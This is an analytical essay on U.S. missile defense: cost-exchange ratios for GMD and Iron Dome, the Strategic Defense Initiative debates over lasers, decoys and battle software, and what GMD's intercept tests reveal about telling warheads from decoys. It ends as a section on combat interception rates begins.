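Even the $111 million figure excludes silos and other equipment. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a new field of 60 midcourse interceptors would cost about $15 billion to build and equip, according to ISS Tracker's *Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion price tag for Golden Dome*. That is about $250 million per interceptor.

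The attacker's costs are harder to estimate. North Korea doesn't publish the price of its decoys, so the table uses an assumed $1 million for a balloon and its release gear, which is probably far too high. For Iron Dome, it uses rough figures common in the press of about $50,000 for an interceptor and $500 for a homemade rocket, though factory-made rockets cost much more.

| Added attack | Attacker's cost | Defender's response | Defender's cost | Ratio |
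|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decoy | $1 million (assumed) | Four GMD interceptors at $70 million | $280 million | 280 |
| One decoy | $1 million (assumed) | Four successors at $111 million | $444 million | 444 |
| One decoy | $1 million (assumed) | Four successors at $498 million | $1,992 million | About 2,000 |
| One homemade rocket | $500 (rough) | One Iron Dome interceptor | $50,000 (rough) | 100 |

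The successor will carry several kill vehicles, which should improve its ratio. With four, for example, one interceptor could take all four shots, and the ratio at the purchase price would fall from 444 to 111. The ratio is also lower if the attacker adds a whole missile without decoys, and GMD's would fall below one if that missile and its warhead cost North Korea more than $280 million.

Iron Dome also loses by this measure. It ignores rockets heading for open ground, so it engages only about half of those fired, but this still leaves the ratio at 50 per rocket launched, down from 100. The contest is offense-dominant in the same sense that critics apply to GMD. Israel can keep paying because it is much richer than the groups in Gaza and has American help, although its interceptor stocks can run low in a long war.

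Supporters of Iron Dome reply that the interceptor's cost should be compared with the damage the rocket would have done, not with the rocket's price. At p = 0.55, a $50,000 shot is worth its cost if the rocket would cause more than about $91,000 of damage. A rocket heading for an apartment building would easily exceed that, even without counting the lives inside.

The same argument applies to nuclear attack. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Future of Homeland Missile Defenses* (2021) calls a Chinese or Russian nuclear attack very unlikely, but warns that "the cost of being wrong is great." If four interceptors really had a 96% chance of saving a city of a million people, they would cost less than $300 per life saved in an attack. In the example with five decoys per warhead, GMD still stops four of the ten warheads on average. Saving four cities would be a major achievement, even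 though it would fail a test that requires stopping all ten warheads.

This is the best argument for a leaky nuclear defense, and the cost-exchange ratio doesn't refute it. But the damage prevented depends on how the attacker responds. If each of the ten missiles releases 100 balloons instead of five, the 44 interceptors face 1,010 objects and stop about a quarter of one warhead on average. The extra balloons cost the attacker less than $1 billion, even at $1 million each. To stop four warheads again, the defender would need about 700 more interceptors, costing $49 billion.

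A group in Gaza can respond to Iron Dome by firing more rockets, but Israel can still prevent most of the damage as long as it can afford the interceptors. North Korea may be able to make GMD nearly worthless with decoys made from a few hundred kilograms of coated plastic. The argument based on damage prevented therefore works for GMD only if North Korea can't make good decoys or the defender can tell them from warheads.

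## What did the Strategic Defense Initiative debate settle?

The case against midcourse defense reached a wide public in March 1968, when the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe published "Anti-Ballistic-Missile Systems" in *Scientific American*. They examined Sentinel, a planned defense of American cities against a small Chinese attack, and argued that China could defeat it cheaply with decoys, chaff and nuclear blackout. Time's *The ABM* reported that Bethe accepted short-range Sprints around missile silos but criticized Spartan, the improved Zeus, because it had to pick out warheads in space. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each side two defended areas with 100 interceptors in each. The limit was cut to one area in 1974. The treaty also banned the development and testing of defenses based in space.

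Both governments had reason to fear that a defense would provoke more offense, because the United States had already reacted that way. The Defense Science Board's *Report of the Task Force on Ballistic Missile Defense* (1966) noted that the United States was speeding up its own countermeasures because the Soviet Union was building defenses around its cities, though the task force still wanted an American defense.

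President Reagan reopened the question of missile defense in March 1983, when he called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. *The President's Strategic Defense Initiative* (Caldwell, 1985) describes it as research into whether the United States could deploy an effective non-nuclear defense within 20 to 30 years. Over the next decade, analysts ruled out a near-perfect shield made from the beam weapons foreseeable at the time. The later, more modest designs were cancelled before anyone had tested them properly, and nobody learned how well Soviet decoys or American battle software would have worked.

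### Four layers and a hundredfold gap

SDI's planners wanted to attack missiles in four layers: boost, post-boost, midcourse and terminal. In the post-boost layer, a small maneuvering stage called a bus releases the warheads and decoys one after another. If each layer stopped 80% of what reached it, and the layers failed independently, only 16 of 10,000 warheads would get through. Without the boost and post-boost layers, 400 would get through, and the midcourse layer would also face every decoy. The boost layer mattered most because a single hit on an SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, could destroy all ten of its warheads.

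A panel led by James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, made the technical case for the program. According to a program summary published by the Reagan Library (2025), the panel concluded that powerful new technologies justified a major effort to provide options for defense. The panel therefore judged that research was worth funding, but did not settle whether a defense would work.

The most ambitious of these technologies were beam weapons, which could in principle reach a rising missile from thousands of kilometers away. The designs included chemical lasers on satellites, ground-based lasers reflected by mirrors in orbit, beams of atomic particles, and X-ray lasers powered by a nuclear explosion. A simplified calculation shows what a laser has to do:

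spot width ≈ 2.4 × wavelength × range ÷ mirror width

time to destroy one missile = energy needed per unit area × spot area ÷ laser power

A hydrogen fluoride laser has a wavelength of 2.7 millionths of a meter. With a perfect mirror 10 m wide, it makes a spot about 2 m across on a missile 3,000 km away. If it takes 1,000 joules per square centimeter to burn through the missile's skin, a 200-kilowatt laser needs about two and a half minutes per missile, which is nearly the whole boost phase.

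In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society, with access to classified work, reported that chemical lasers had passed 200 kilowatts but needed at least 100 times that power. Every candidate beam weapon fell short in power and beam quality by a factor of at least 100, and some by much more. The panel expected it to take at least a decade of research just to decide whether such weapons could be effective. SDI's managers called this unduly pessimistic, but the program ended without a laser of the required power in orbit.

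Critics also assumed that the Soviet Union would respond with countermeasures. In *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense*, Bethe, Garwin and colleagues (1984) drew on their work for a Union of Concerned Scientists panel that had considered cheap countermeasures to each layer of the defense. Against lasers, the attacker could add a heat-resistant coating or spin the rocket so that the beam doesn't stay on one spot. It could also build fast-burn missiles, whose engines burn for about one minute instead of three. The table applies some of these countermeasures to the laser above. It assumes that the laser can't fire during the first 30 seconds, while the missile is in thick air, and that it switches targets instantly.

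| Case | Seconds per missile | Seconds available | Missiles destroyed by one satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200-kilowatt laser | 150 | 150 | 1 |
| Laser 100 times as powerful | 1.5 | 150 | 100 |
| Same laser, missiles ten times as resistant | 15 | 150 | 10 |
| Same laser, resistant fast-burn missiles | 15 | 30 | 2 |

The responses cancel nearly all of the hundredfold improvement. But a coating adds weight, a fast-burn missile carries less, and the Soviet Union would have had to modify or replace about 1,400 ICBMs.

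Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, reviewed the beam weapons for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, Carter (1984) judged the prospect of a near-perfect defense too remote to guide public expectations or policy. SDI supporters attacked the office itself. In *Reassessing the Office of Technology*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, Warner (1984) argued that politics might be influencing the office's reviews. But the physicists' 1987 findings on laser power didn't depend on Carter's findings.

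### The argument over satellite counts

The critics made mistakes too. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes and is within reach of any one missile field for only a few minutes, so a defense needs many satellites in orbit for each one that can fire. In early 1984 the Union of Concerned Scientists estimated that a laser defense would need 2,400. Its members soon cut this to 800 and then to about 300. Robert Jastrow, a physicist who supported SDI, put the number at about 100. He accused the critics of inflating the cost of defense with bad arithmetic, and he was right that their first figure was far too high.

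A related dispute, over how many satellites the defender would have to add if the Soviet Union built more missiles, mattered more for the cost-exchange ratio. Gregory Canavan, a physicist at Los Alamos, argued that the number grows only with the square root of the number of missiles. If the missiles are spread over a wide area and the defender doubles its satellites, each laser has half as much ground to cover, so its targets are closer. Because the area of a laser's spot shrinks with the square of the distance, each laser also works twice as fast. Twice as many lasers, each working twice as fast, can destroy four times as many missiles.

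Garwin replied that the attacker could put all its new missiles in one place. Doubling the satellites would then double the number of lasers in range, but would hardly change the average distance to the target. If 100 satellites can handle 1,400 missiles, another 1,400 would require 41 more satellites if spread over the same area, but about 100 more if packed together. The Soviet Union would choose where to put them, so Garwin's was the safer assumption for planning, although building a large new missile field would take years.

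Neither calculation gives the price of a satellite, and both sides of the debate were estimating the cost of weapons that nobody had built, so it was easy to make extreme claims about cost. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* cites a Soviet claim that effective countermeasures would cost only 1 to 2 percent as much as the defense. It argues that they would cost much more than that and that the cost-exchange ratio was no longer a sound reason to oppose SDI.

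### Phase one and its decoys

By January 1987 the Pentagon wanted to start with a simpler system. *SDI Briefing*, a memo from Tobey and Steiner to Reagan's national security adviser, describes a plan for 210 satellites with ten interceptors each, up to 1,000 ground-based interceptors that would work above the atmosphere, and 40 rocket-launched tracking probes. Deployment could begin as early as 1993 and would cost roughly $32 billion to $60 billion through 2001. The two officials called this a "thin" defense, and it would have fallen far short of making nuclear missiles obsolete.

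This first phase would rely mainly on midcourse interception, so the chief scientist of the Army's Strategic Defense Command asked for a review of discrimination between warheads and decoys. The panel wrote that the sensors would need to identify more than 75% of the warheads, and that the false targets they mistook for warheads should number less than a quarter of the real ones (Army Science Board, 1989). The panel thought an all-out Soviet attack might include 10,000 warheads and a million decoys and other countermeasures, in which case the sensors could mistake no more than one in 400 of the false objects for a warhead. Many of those objects would be simple balloons, which are easier to rule out than good replicas.

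The panel could not say whether phase one would meet this standard. The United States had good radar data on Soviet warheads in flight tests but no infrared data. Its own infrared experiments had almost always produced results that the best computer model couldn't explain. It had even less data on Soviet decoys, because as far as the panel knew the Soviet Union had none in service. American engineers would have to invent likely Soviet decoys and test against those, which might give Soviet designers ideas.

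Some proposed solutions would work only if the attacker didn't counter them. One depended on heat leaking through an insulating shroud around the warhead, but the Army showed that a slightly thicker shroud would defeat it. The panel concluded that discrimination would be a continuing race and could never be finally "solved."

The panel was equally skeptical of the critics' decoys. Making convincing decoys in large numbers would be very difficult, and the Soviet Union probably couldn't do it in time for its first response to SDI. A light replica might weigh only 2 to 5 percent as much as a warhead, but exhaust from the bus could make it wobble and reveal it as a decoy. Because the panel was working for the defense program and still called the question unresolved, its judgment is good evidence that the Pentagon had no proven answer to decoys, but much weaker evidence that the attacker was bound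 to win.

### Could anyone trust the software?

The computer scientist David Parnas raised an objection that would apply even if every sensor and weapon worked. He had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft and did not oppose defense research. In June 1985 he resigned from an SDI panel on battle management, which means tracking objects, assigning weapons and checking the results. He explained why in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

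A bridge that holds ten tonnes and fifteen tonnes will almost certainly hold twelve, because a small change in the load has a small effect. Engineers can therefore learn a lot about a bridge from a few tests. A few tests reveal less about software, because a slightly different input can send a program down a different path, and a large program has far too many paths to test. Programmers find the remaining errors when people use the software under realistic conditions, and then fix them.

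Missile defense would offer no such opportunity. Nobody could stage a realistic Soviet attack as a rehearsal, and the real battle would be too short for repairs. The programmers would have to guess at the behavior of warheads and decoys that the Soviets could change at the last minute. Parts of the network might also be destroyed during the battle. Parnas knew of software that kept working after partial failures, but only under three conditions, none of which SDI met: the failures were predictable and independent, the computers had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm.

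John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, replied in *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. This is true, but verification shows only that a program meets its specification. For SDI, the specification would include guesses about Soviet weapons, and a verified program could still fail if a guess was wrong.

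In late 1985 the Eastport group, which advised SDI, gave a more practical answer by recommending a defense made of loosely connected parts that could fight without close central control. Engineers could then test each part separately, and one error would be less likely to disable everything. This would have helped, but the parts would still rely on the same assumptions about the enemy, and no test could show how they would all behave under attack.

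The historian Rebecca Slayton, in *Arguments that Count* (2013), compares how physicists and computer scientists argued about missile defense. Physicists could calculate how far a laser fell short of the power it needed. Computer scientists had no equation for the chance that a huge, untested program would fail, so they relied on experience from earlier projects and took much longer to win the same authority.

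Official reviewers eventually shared Parnas's concern. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) examined the program's technology, survivability and software. The Los Angeles Times' *Catastrophic Failure* summarized its finding as a very good chance that the defense would fail catastrophically the first and only time anyone needed it. The actual chance is unknown because no one ever wrote the complete software. Parnas's more limited point, that nobody would have had good grounds to trust the software before the first attack, holds up better.

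### Why Nitze set a test that SDI might fail

On February 20, 1985, Paul Nitze, the Reagan administration's most experienced arms adviser, gave a speech in Philadelphia that set three conditions for deploying any defense. It had to be effective, able to survive an attack on itself, and cheaper to expand than the offense needed to overcome the expansion (a cost-exchange ratio below one). Reagan made the last two conditions official policy that May in the White House's *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985).

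The directive explains both tests as ways to prevent war and an arms race. If a defense is easy to destroy, the enemy has a reason to strike it first in a crisis. If missiles cost less than the defenses against them, the enemy has a reason to build more. The Office of Technology Assessment also warned in a 1985 study that each side would have a strong incentive to add offensive arms unless it was sure it couldn't afford to overcome the other's defenses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congressional Study Raises Questions on ‘Star Wars’*.

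Nitze also had a negotiating plan in which both sides would make deep cuts in nuclear weapons and then move gradually toward defenses. The plan could work only if neither side gained by building more missiles during the transition.

People in and around the administration disagreed about Nitze's motives. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, quotes Daniel Graham, a retired general who campaigned for missile defense, as saying that the criteria were meant "to kill" SDI. William Burns, a general who had served on one of Nitze's negotiating teams, said they were meant to stop only an early, imprudent deployment. Tobey and Steiner's memo fits Burns's account better. They credited the criteria with protecting SDI from the charge that it was destabilizing, and warned that dropping the cost test would severely damage the program politically.

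Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger disliked the cost test because the first deployment would have large fixed costs. If planners divided the whole cost of a satellite network among its first few interceptors, almost any defense would fail the test. Tobey and Steiner accepted that he had a point and helped broker a compromise that kept the principle but removed specific cost comparisons from the policy guidance. This protected early deployment from an unfair comparison but also made the test much harder to fail.

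They had more serious doubts about survivability. When the White House asked how the satellites would survive, the Pentagon sent a half-page answer. The answer covered 32 Soviet interceptors around Moscow and 20 anti-satellite weapons, but left out reloads, a large Soviet laser, and ballistic missiles that the Soviet Union could reprogram to hit targets in orbit. An attacker could destroy just enough satellites to open a gap in the defense, then launch its missiles through it.

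Brilliant Pebbles, which SDI adopted in 1990, was partly an answer to this problem. Lowell Wood and his colleagues at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory proposed replacing the large satellites with thousands of small interceptors, each orbiting alone with its own sensors and computer. The attacker would have many more targets to find, and the defense would depend less on central software. But most interceptors would still be out of range at any moment, and fast-burn missiles would still leave them less time to intercept.

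In 1991 President George H. W. Bush reduced the goal to stopping a limited attack of up to 200 warheads, with about 1,000 pebbles as one part of the defense. Three test flights between 1990 and 1992 produced no interception. The Clinton administration canceled the project in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed and the Pentagon shifted its attention to shorter-range missiles. Early test failures are common in weapons programs, and the cancellation was as much political as technical, so it remains unknown whether Brilliant Pebbles could have met Nitze's criteria.

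### Did an imperfect defense have to work?

Many supporters never claimed that SDI would be leakproof. The Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Defense* (1984) argued that new weapons could stop "a substantial portion" of an attack, and supporters thought this would be enough to make a Soviet planner doubt that a first strike would succeed.

Simple arithmetic supports part of this. If two warheads head for each of 1,000 American missile silos and the defense stops half of the warheads at random, about 250 silos will not be hit. But if the defense stops half of 10,000 warheads aimed at cities and other targets, 5,000 still get through. Like the case for Safeguard, the argument from uncertainty is about protecting the ability to retaliate, which Reagan's directive had expressly ruled out as SDI's only goal.

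A leaky defense can also look threatening. The same directive warned that Soviet defenses might stop a weakened American retaliation after a Soviet first strike. Soviet planners could have said the same about SDI, which might fail against a full attack but stop the few Soviet missiles left after an American first strike. Neither effect's influence on a real decision was ever tested.

Supporters also credit SDI with putting pressure on Moscow, and it did get Soviet attention. Soviet negotiators returned to arms talks in Geneva in 1985 and pressed hard for a ban on "space-strike arms." At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan's refusal to confine SDI to the laboratory blocked an agreement on very deep cuts in nuclear weapons. In 1987, however, Mikhail Gorbachev stopped demanding limits on SDI as a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and he and Reagan signed the treaty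 that December.

The stronger claim, that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union or forced it to give in, has less support. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, examined Soviet documents and concluded in 2017 that SDI had not greatly increased the Soviet military burden. Soviet planners came to favor cheaper countermeasures over building a matching defense.

The critics' political forecast also remains untested. Bethe and colleagues expected SDI to trigger a major expansion of the arms race. According to a record by Deputy Secretary Kenneth Dam in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on Nitze's speech, Moscow was arguing that it would have to build more ICBMs if SDI went ahead. Instead, the two countries agreed in 1991 to cut their long-range nuclear forces. But the United States had not deployed any of SDI's defenses, so the Soviet Union never had to decide whether to build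 more ICBMs in response.

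## What have tests of the US midcourse defense shown?

Unlike the defenses planned under SDI, GMD has been built, and its developers have tried to hit a target with it 20 times since 1999. These tests show that a kill vehicle can find and strike a warhead-sized object in space. They provide very little evidence about whether it could tell a warhead from good decoys, because no GMD test has included good decoys, as far as the public record shows.

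### How GMD works, and why it went into service early

According to the American Physical Society, GMD's 44 interceptors depend on a chain of sensors that includes the warning satellites, two radars in Japan, and five large tracking radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Britain and Greenland. The tracking radars use long wavelengths, so they show little detail.

Two other radars are meant to find the warhead. The Sea-Based X-band Radar is on a floating platform based in Hawaii. It provides the finest detail, but the Navy has to move it into position before the attack, and its field of view is too narrow to track several ICBMs at once. The Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska can track several missiles, but its longer wavelength gives less detail. After a kill vehicle separates from its booster, it can receive only limited information from the ground, so much of the final choice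 of target depends on its own infrared sensor.

In 1998 a panel led by General Larry Welch warned that the national missile defense program was in a "rush to failure." Four years later, President George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty and ordered a working defense by 2004. To meet the deadline, the Pentagon exempted GMD from its usual "fly before you buy" rule and relied on technology that existed largely as prototypes. It put most of the interceptors in silos before any of the same design had hit a target.

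There was a case for hurrying, because an unreliable defense could be better than none if North Korea might soon have a missile that could reach the United States. But Pentagon officials later acknowledged that the schedule and weak oversight had caused serious design and reliability problems. Over about 15 years, the Missile Defense Agency made seven major attempts to fix the kill vehicle. It canceled the last, a full redesign, in 2019 after its cost had tripled.

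### Eleven hits in 20 attempts

The number of successes depends on whether one includes a September 2006 test in which the interceptor struck its target a glancing blow that didn't destroy the mock warhead. The Missile Defense Agency counts this test as a success, but Wright (2019), in *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018*, does not. The American Physical Society's total of 11 evidently leaves it out too, since only eight of the 20 tests failed outright. The total is 12 by the agency's standard.

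Wright also explains the eight failures. In two tests the kill vehicle never separated from its booster, and in the others the kill vehicle or another part of the interceptor malfunctioned. No failure involved a working kill vehicle choosing a decoy over the warhead. The failures are therefore evidence about GMD's reliability but not about its ability to tell warheads from decoys.

Twenty tests are very few even for measuring reliability. If the tests had been identical trials, 11 hits would be consistent with a true hit rate from about 32% to 77%, at 95% confidence. In the earlier example, where four interceptors are fired at each of ten missiles without decoys, the chance of stopping all ten would be 9% with a 32% hit rate and 97% with a 77% hit rate.

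The tests also weren't identical, because the deployed interceptors carry three types of kill vehicle, each with a different success rate. The recent record is better, with four hits in four attempts since 2014, and GMD may well have become more reliable. But a system with a true hit rate of 55% would still hit four out of four about one time in 11.

More tests would narrow the range, but each one costs $200 million to $300 million, and the agency has few spare interceptors. The Navy, by comparison, test-fires about five Trident II missiles a year.

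The only test with more than one interceptor was on March 25, 2019. Two interceptors flew from California against one ICBM-range target launched from Kwajalein. According to the Missile Defense Agency statement quoted in Wasserbly's *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says*, the first interceptor destroyed the mock warhead, and the second examined the debris, found no other warhead and hit the "most lethal object" it could identify.

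This showed that a kill vehicle can cope with the wreckage from an earlier hit, as it would have to when GMD fires several interceptors at one object. But an unofficial video suggests that the two launches were only about 50 seconds apart, so the second interceptor was probably in the air well before anyone knew whether the first had hit. Shoot-look-shoot therefore remained untested. GMD has also never been tested against several attacking missiles at once.

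The latest intercept test was on December 11, 2023. Roaten's *US MDA performs first intercept test with selected stage booster upgrade* reports that a C-17 transport plane released an intermediate-range target over the Pacific, and the interceptor hit it without igniting its third stage. Leaving the third stage unlit releases the kill vehicle earlier, so it can intercept a target closer to the interceptor's launch site, which gives controllers more time before they must fire. An agency spokeswoman said that, with future sensor improvements, they would also have time to assess the first shot and fire again. However, the target was slower than an ICBM warhead, so the hit adds little evidence about GMD's main task.

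There have been no newer intercept tests to add to the count. The Pentagon's testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), lists no GMD intercept tests in the year to September 2025. The first large tests for Golden Dome, in 2026, focused on software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

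The agency did test the Long Range Discrimination Radar on June 23, 2025, using an air-launched target that flew more than 2,000 km off Alaska's southern coast. According to the agency's own account, Hair (2025), *Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) successfully tracks ballistic missile during test (FTX-26a)*, the radar tracked the target and passed data to GMD, which simulated an engagement. The agency had installed the radar in 2021, but this was the first time it had tracked a live target representing an ICBM. Breaking Defense's *Missile Defense Agency’s long-range radar tracks ICBM test target for first time* reports that the agency had planned the test for fiscal 2022, then called off a second attempt in 2023 because of a problem with the target.

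The radar is meant to tell warheads from decoys, but the published results cover only detecting, tracking and reporting. These are necessary first steps, but the radar could succeed at them without being able to recognize a warhead inside a balloon.

### What the kill vehicle had to recognize

The kill vehicle's sensors detect only points of light until the last moments, so it has to distinguish a warhead from a balloon by their brightness in several infrared bands and how that brightness fluctuates. The table summarizes Wright's account of the first 18 tests. The target missile's spent upper stage was usually also in view.

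| Tests | Result | Decoys | Brightness compared with the mock warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Hit | One balloon, 2.2 m wide | About six times as bright |
| 2000 (two) | Both failed | Same type; one didn't inflate properly | Same, when inflated |
| 2001 (two) | Both hit | One balloon, 1.7 m wide | Probably more than three times as bright |
| March and October 2002 | Both hit | One balloon, 1.7 m wide, and two of 0.6 m | Large one about three times as bright; small ones a third to a half as bright |
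| December 2002, 2004, 2005 | All failed | Interceptors failed before the final approach | No comparison |
| 2006, 2007 | Glancing blow, then a hit | None | No comparison |
| 2008 | Hit | Planned, but not released | No comparison |
| 2010 (two), 2013 | All failed | Planned | No comparison |
| 2014 | Hit | Apparently two | Not published; the agency rated discrimination near its minimum level of difficulty |
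| 2017 | Hit | Apparently one | Much dimmer |

In seven of the nine clear hits, GMD had to distinguish the mock warhead from decoys, but the decoys were easy to tell apart from it. In two earlier flights, in 1997 and 1998, a kill vehicle flew past a group of objects to observe them and couldn't distinguish some of them from the mock warhead. Wright reports that the later intercept tests left out the difficult decoys.

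The developers had a reasonable motive for starting with easy decoys. They mainly wanted to prove that hit-to-kill worked at all, and a difficult decoy would have made it harder to learn from a miss. That motive explains the 1999 tests much better than those of 2014 and 2017, when GMD had already been in service for a decade or more.

Before the tests, engineers had also loaded the kill vehicle's computer with the expected appearance of the warhead and the decoys. In the July 2000 test, the decoy balloon failed to inflate properly. General Ronald Kadish, who ran the program, said on camera, "The decoy is not going to look exactly like what we expected," and added that this was a problem for the system. The kill vehicle then failed to separate from its booster, so the test didn't show how serious the problem was.

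Several other conditions made interception easier. According to the American Physical Society, planners timed every successful test so that the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. Only the 2017 and 2019 tests used ICBM-range targets. In 2017 the mock warhead was spinning steadily, which gave the kill vehicle a constant point of light to steer toward. A tumbling warhead would flicker, and North Korea could let its warheads tumble with little drawback, because its missiles aren't very accurate anyway.

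The arrangement of the objects mattered as well. The kill vehicle's field of view is about one degree wide, so the width it can see is:

visible width ≈ distance × 0.0175

This gives a view about 9 km wide at a distance of 500 km, but only 1.3 km wide ten seconds before impact, at the 7.4 km/s closing speed of the first test in 2001. Wright calculates that the objects in that test were so far apart that, if the kill vehicle had approached them from the side, it could not have seen them all during the last 70 seconds. But the target missile released them almost in a line along the kill vehicle's path, so all three stayed in view until very late. He suspects that other tests used the same arrangement, but the Pentagon hasn't published their layouts.

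A kill vehicle that detects only in the last second that it is heading for the wrong object can barely change course. Even an advanced design that could accelerate sideways at 4 g would move only about 20 m in that second, while the real warhead might be kilometers away.

### Four reviews and their disagreements

Four independent reviews since 2010 have identified discrimination as a central weakness of midcourse defense, but they differ on how far it can be fixed.

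In 2010 JASON credited the agency with a good record of hitting test warheads, though often under conditions that didn't challenge discrimination. It also reported that the agency had sponsored a "Red Team" of scientists with no inside knowledge to attack its theory of discrimination. The agency later gave them that knowledge and renamed them the Black Team. In 2006 their findings overturned several long-held assumptions, and the agency began new programs in response, but expensive hardware and existing contracts made it hard to change course. JASON wanted an independent body to do this work permanently, designing countermeasures and, where it seemed worthwhile, building them and flying them against the defense.

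The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2011 that interceptors could not realistically hit a missile just after its engines stopped, before it released its decoys. The defense therefore still had to tell warheads from decoys and junk in space. The board called that problem "still not a completely solved" one and warned that the consequences of shooting at junk or decoys would be "dramatic and devastating!" These quotations come from *Missile Defense Intercepts in Space* (Gard 2012), written for an arms control group. Gard considered the first a polite understatement and wanted to suspend deployment, while the board recommended more research and testing.

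In a 2012 study ordered by Congress, the National Academies were more critical of GMD but more optimistic about midcourse defense. They found GMD "deficient with respect to all its fundamental precepts of a cost-effective defense," and attributed this partly to the rush to field a system against an early North Korean threat. They thought their proposed redesign, with several X-band radars watching the threat cloud for much longer, could do better. The Pentagon chose to improve the existing system step by step, so the redesign remains untested.

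The American Physical Society's 2025 study quotes the other three and is the most pessimistic. It accepts that careful engineering could fix some reliability problems but expects discrimination to remain unsolved. It concludes that the drawbacks of the current midcourse program outweigh its potential benefits. That conclusion includes a political judgment about how Russia and China will respond, which flight tests can't settle.

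The reviews agree most strongly that GMD has not shown it can tell warheads from decoys. JASON and the National Academies were more open than the American Physical Society to the possibility that a better system could. No test since has settled that disagreement.

### Why the Pentagon's testers sound more positive

The official judgment of GMD improved after a single test. On May 30, 2017, in the first test against an ICBM-range target, an interceptor hit a target launched from Kwajalein, according to Defense Daily's *MDA Successfully Conducts First Test of GBI Against ICBM-Style Target*. A Pentagon memo dated June 6 described GMD as able to protect the country from multiple intermediate-range and intercontinental missiles with basic countermeasures, ExecutiveGov reports, citing Reuters.

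DOT&E's current judgment, in *Missile Defense System (MDS)* for fiscal 2025, is that GMD has "demonstrated the capability" to defend the country against a small number of missiles that have ranges above 3,000 km and use simple countermeasures, but only if all of the supporting sensors are available. The public report doesn't give a probability of success or define "a small number." A classified version contains more, so DOT&E may have better grounds for its judgment than outsiders can see.

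The same report also lists reasons for caution. Flight tests, ground tests and simulations have all used too narrow a range of countermeasures, jamming and attack sizes. The agency often designs a flight test to demonstrate one new capability, which makes the test less realistic. It has also stopped funding a detailed simulation of the whole missile defense system. DOT&E says nobody can fully assess how effective the system is without that simulation.

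DOT&E's assessment is close to that of the American Physical Society, which also says GMD may provide some capability against one or a few such missiles but expects North Korea to send something harder to stop.

After the 2017 test, the Missile Defense Agency's director, Vice Admiral Jim Syring, said it was realistic, included decoys and reproduced a threat that worried the agency, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*. Syring had access to intelligence about North Korea's missiles, while Wright had to work from a published video. The claim of realism is strongest for the target's range and speed and much weaker for the decoy. The video appears to show a decoy far dimmer than the warhead, and North Korea has no reason to make its decoys so easy to spot.

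### What a staged test can show about an opponent who adapts

A staged test is good evidence about anything the enemy can't change. If a kill vehicle can steer into a meter-long object at more than 7 km/s over the Pacific, the same hardware can probably do so in a war. Tests also expose faults. After the failures to separate, engineers could look for the causes and repair them.

Discrimination is different because the attacker decides what the kill vehicle will see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defense hits the warhead 90% of the time when the decoys are brighter than the warhead, 90% when they are dimmer and 20% when they match it. Testing all three cases equally often would give a success rate of 67%, and leaving out the matching decoys would give 90%. An attacker who knew these figures would use matching decoys and cut the success rate to 20%.

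More generally, if p(c) is the defense's chance of success against countermeasure c:

success in tests = average p(c) over the countermeasures that the tester chose

success against a well-informed attacker = lowest p(c) among the countermeasures the attacker can build

More tests with the same decoys give a more precise estimate of the Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system's success rate against those decoys, but they don't bring that estimate closer to its success rate against the most effective countermeasure. The and latter rate is a worst case for the defender, because a real attacker may not know which countermeasure works best or may fail to build it properly. GMD's success rate against a North Korean attack probably lies somewhere between the two, but its test record isn't enough to determine where.

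Some attacks, such as nuclear blackout, cannot be tested in full. A one-megaton explosion 400 km up would create a charged cloud more than 400 km across. In 1963 the Pentagon found that much smaller and thinner clouds caused errors averaging 4 km in radars of the kind GMD now uses for tracking. Planners have to rely on simulations for these attacks and for flights over populated areas, where safety rules prevent full tests. But according to DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* for fiscal 2024, nobody had yet independently accredited the newer models of enemy missiles or the models of debris from an interception.

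Secrecy and surprise would make the tests more informative. An independent team could design the decoys and launch the target without telling the operators what the decoys look like or when the launch will happen. If a decoy beat GMD, that would prove that GMD has a weakness. A successful intercept would prove less, because North Korean engineers might think of something the team had missed, but repeated successes against capable teams would still be far better evidence than the tests so far.

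The agency has reasons to avoid this. It treats successful tests as a way to discourage other countries from building missiles, so a public failure is politically damaging. Realistic targets also take time to produce. DOT&E has warned since fiscal 2021 that adversaries develop new threats faster than the agency builds the targets and models to represent them, and a single model can take several years to develop.

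## How often does terminal defense succeed in combat?

Combat results are better evidence than staged tests about an opponent who adapts, because in a war the enemy chooses the weapons and the moment of attack. But combat results are harder to count, and the first numbers usually come from governments and armies that have a reason to want them high.

### Three rates from one night

An interception rate is the number of missiles the defense destroyed divided by a total, which can be the number it fired at, the number that threatened something worth protecting, or the number the attacker launched.

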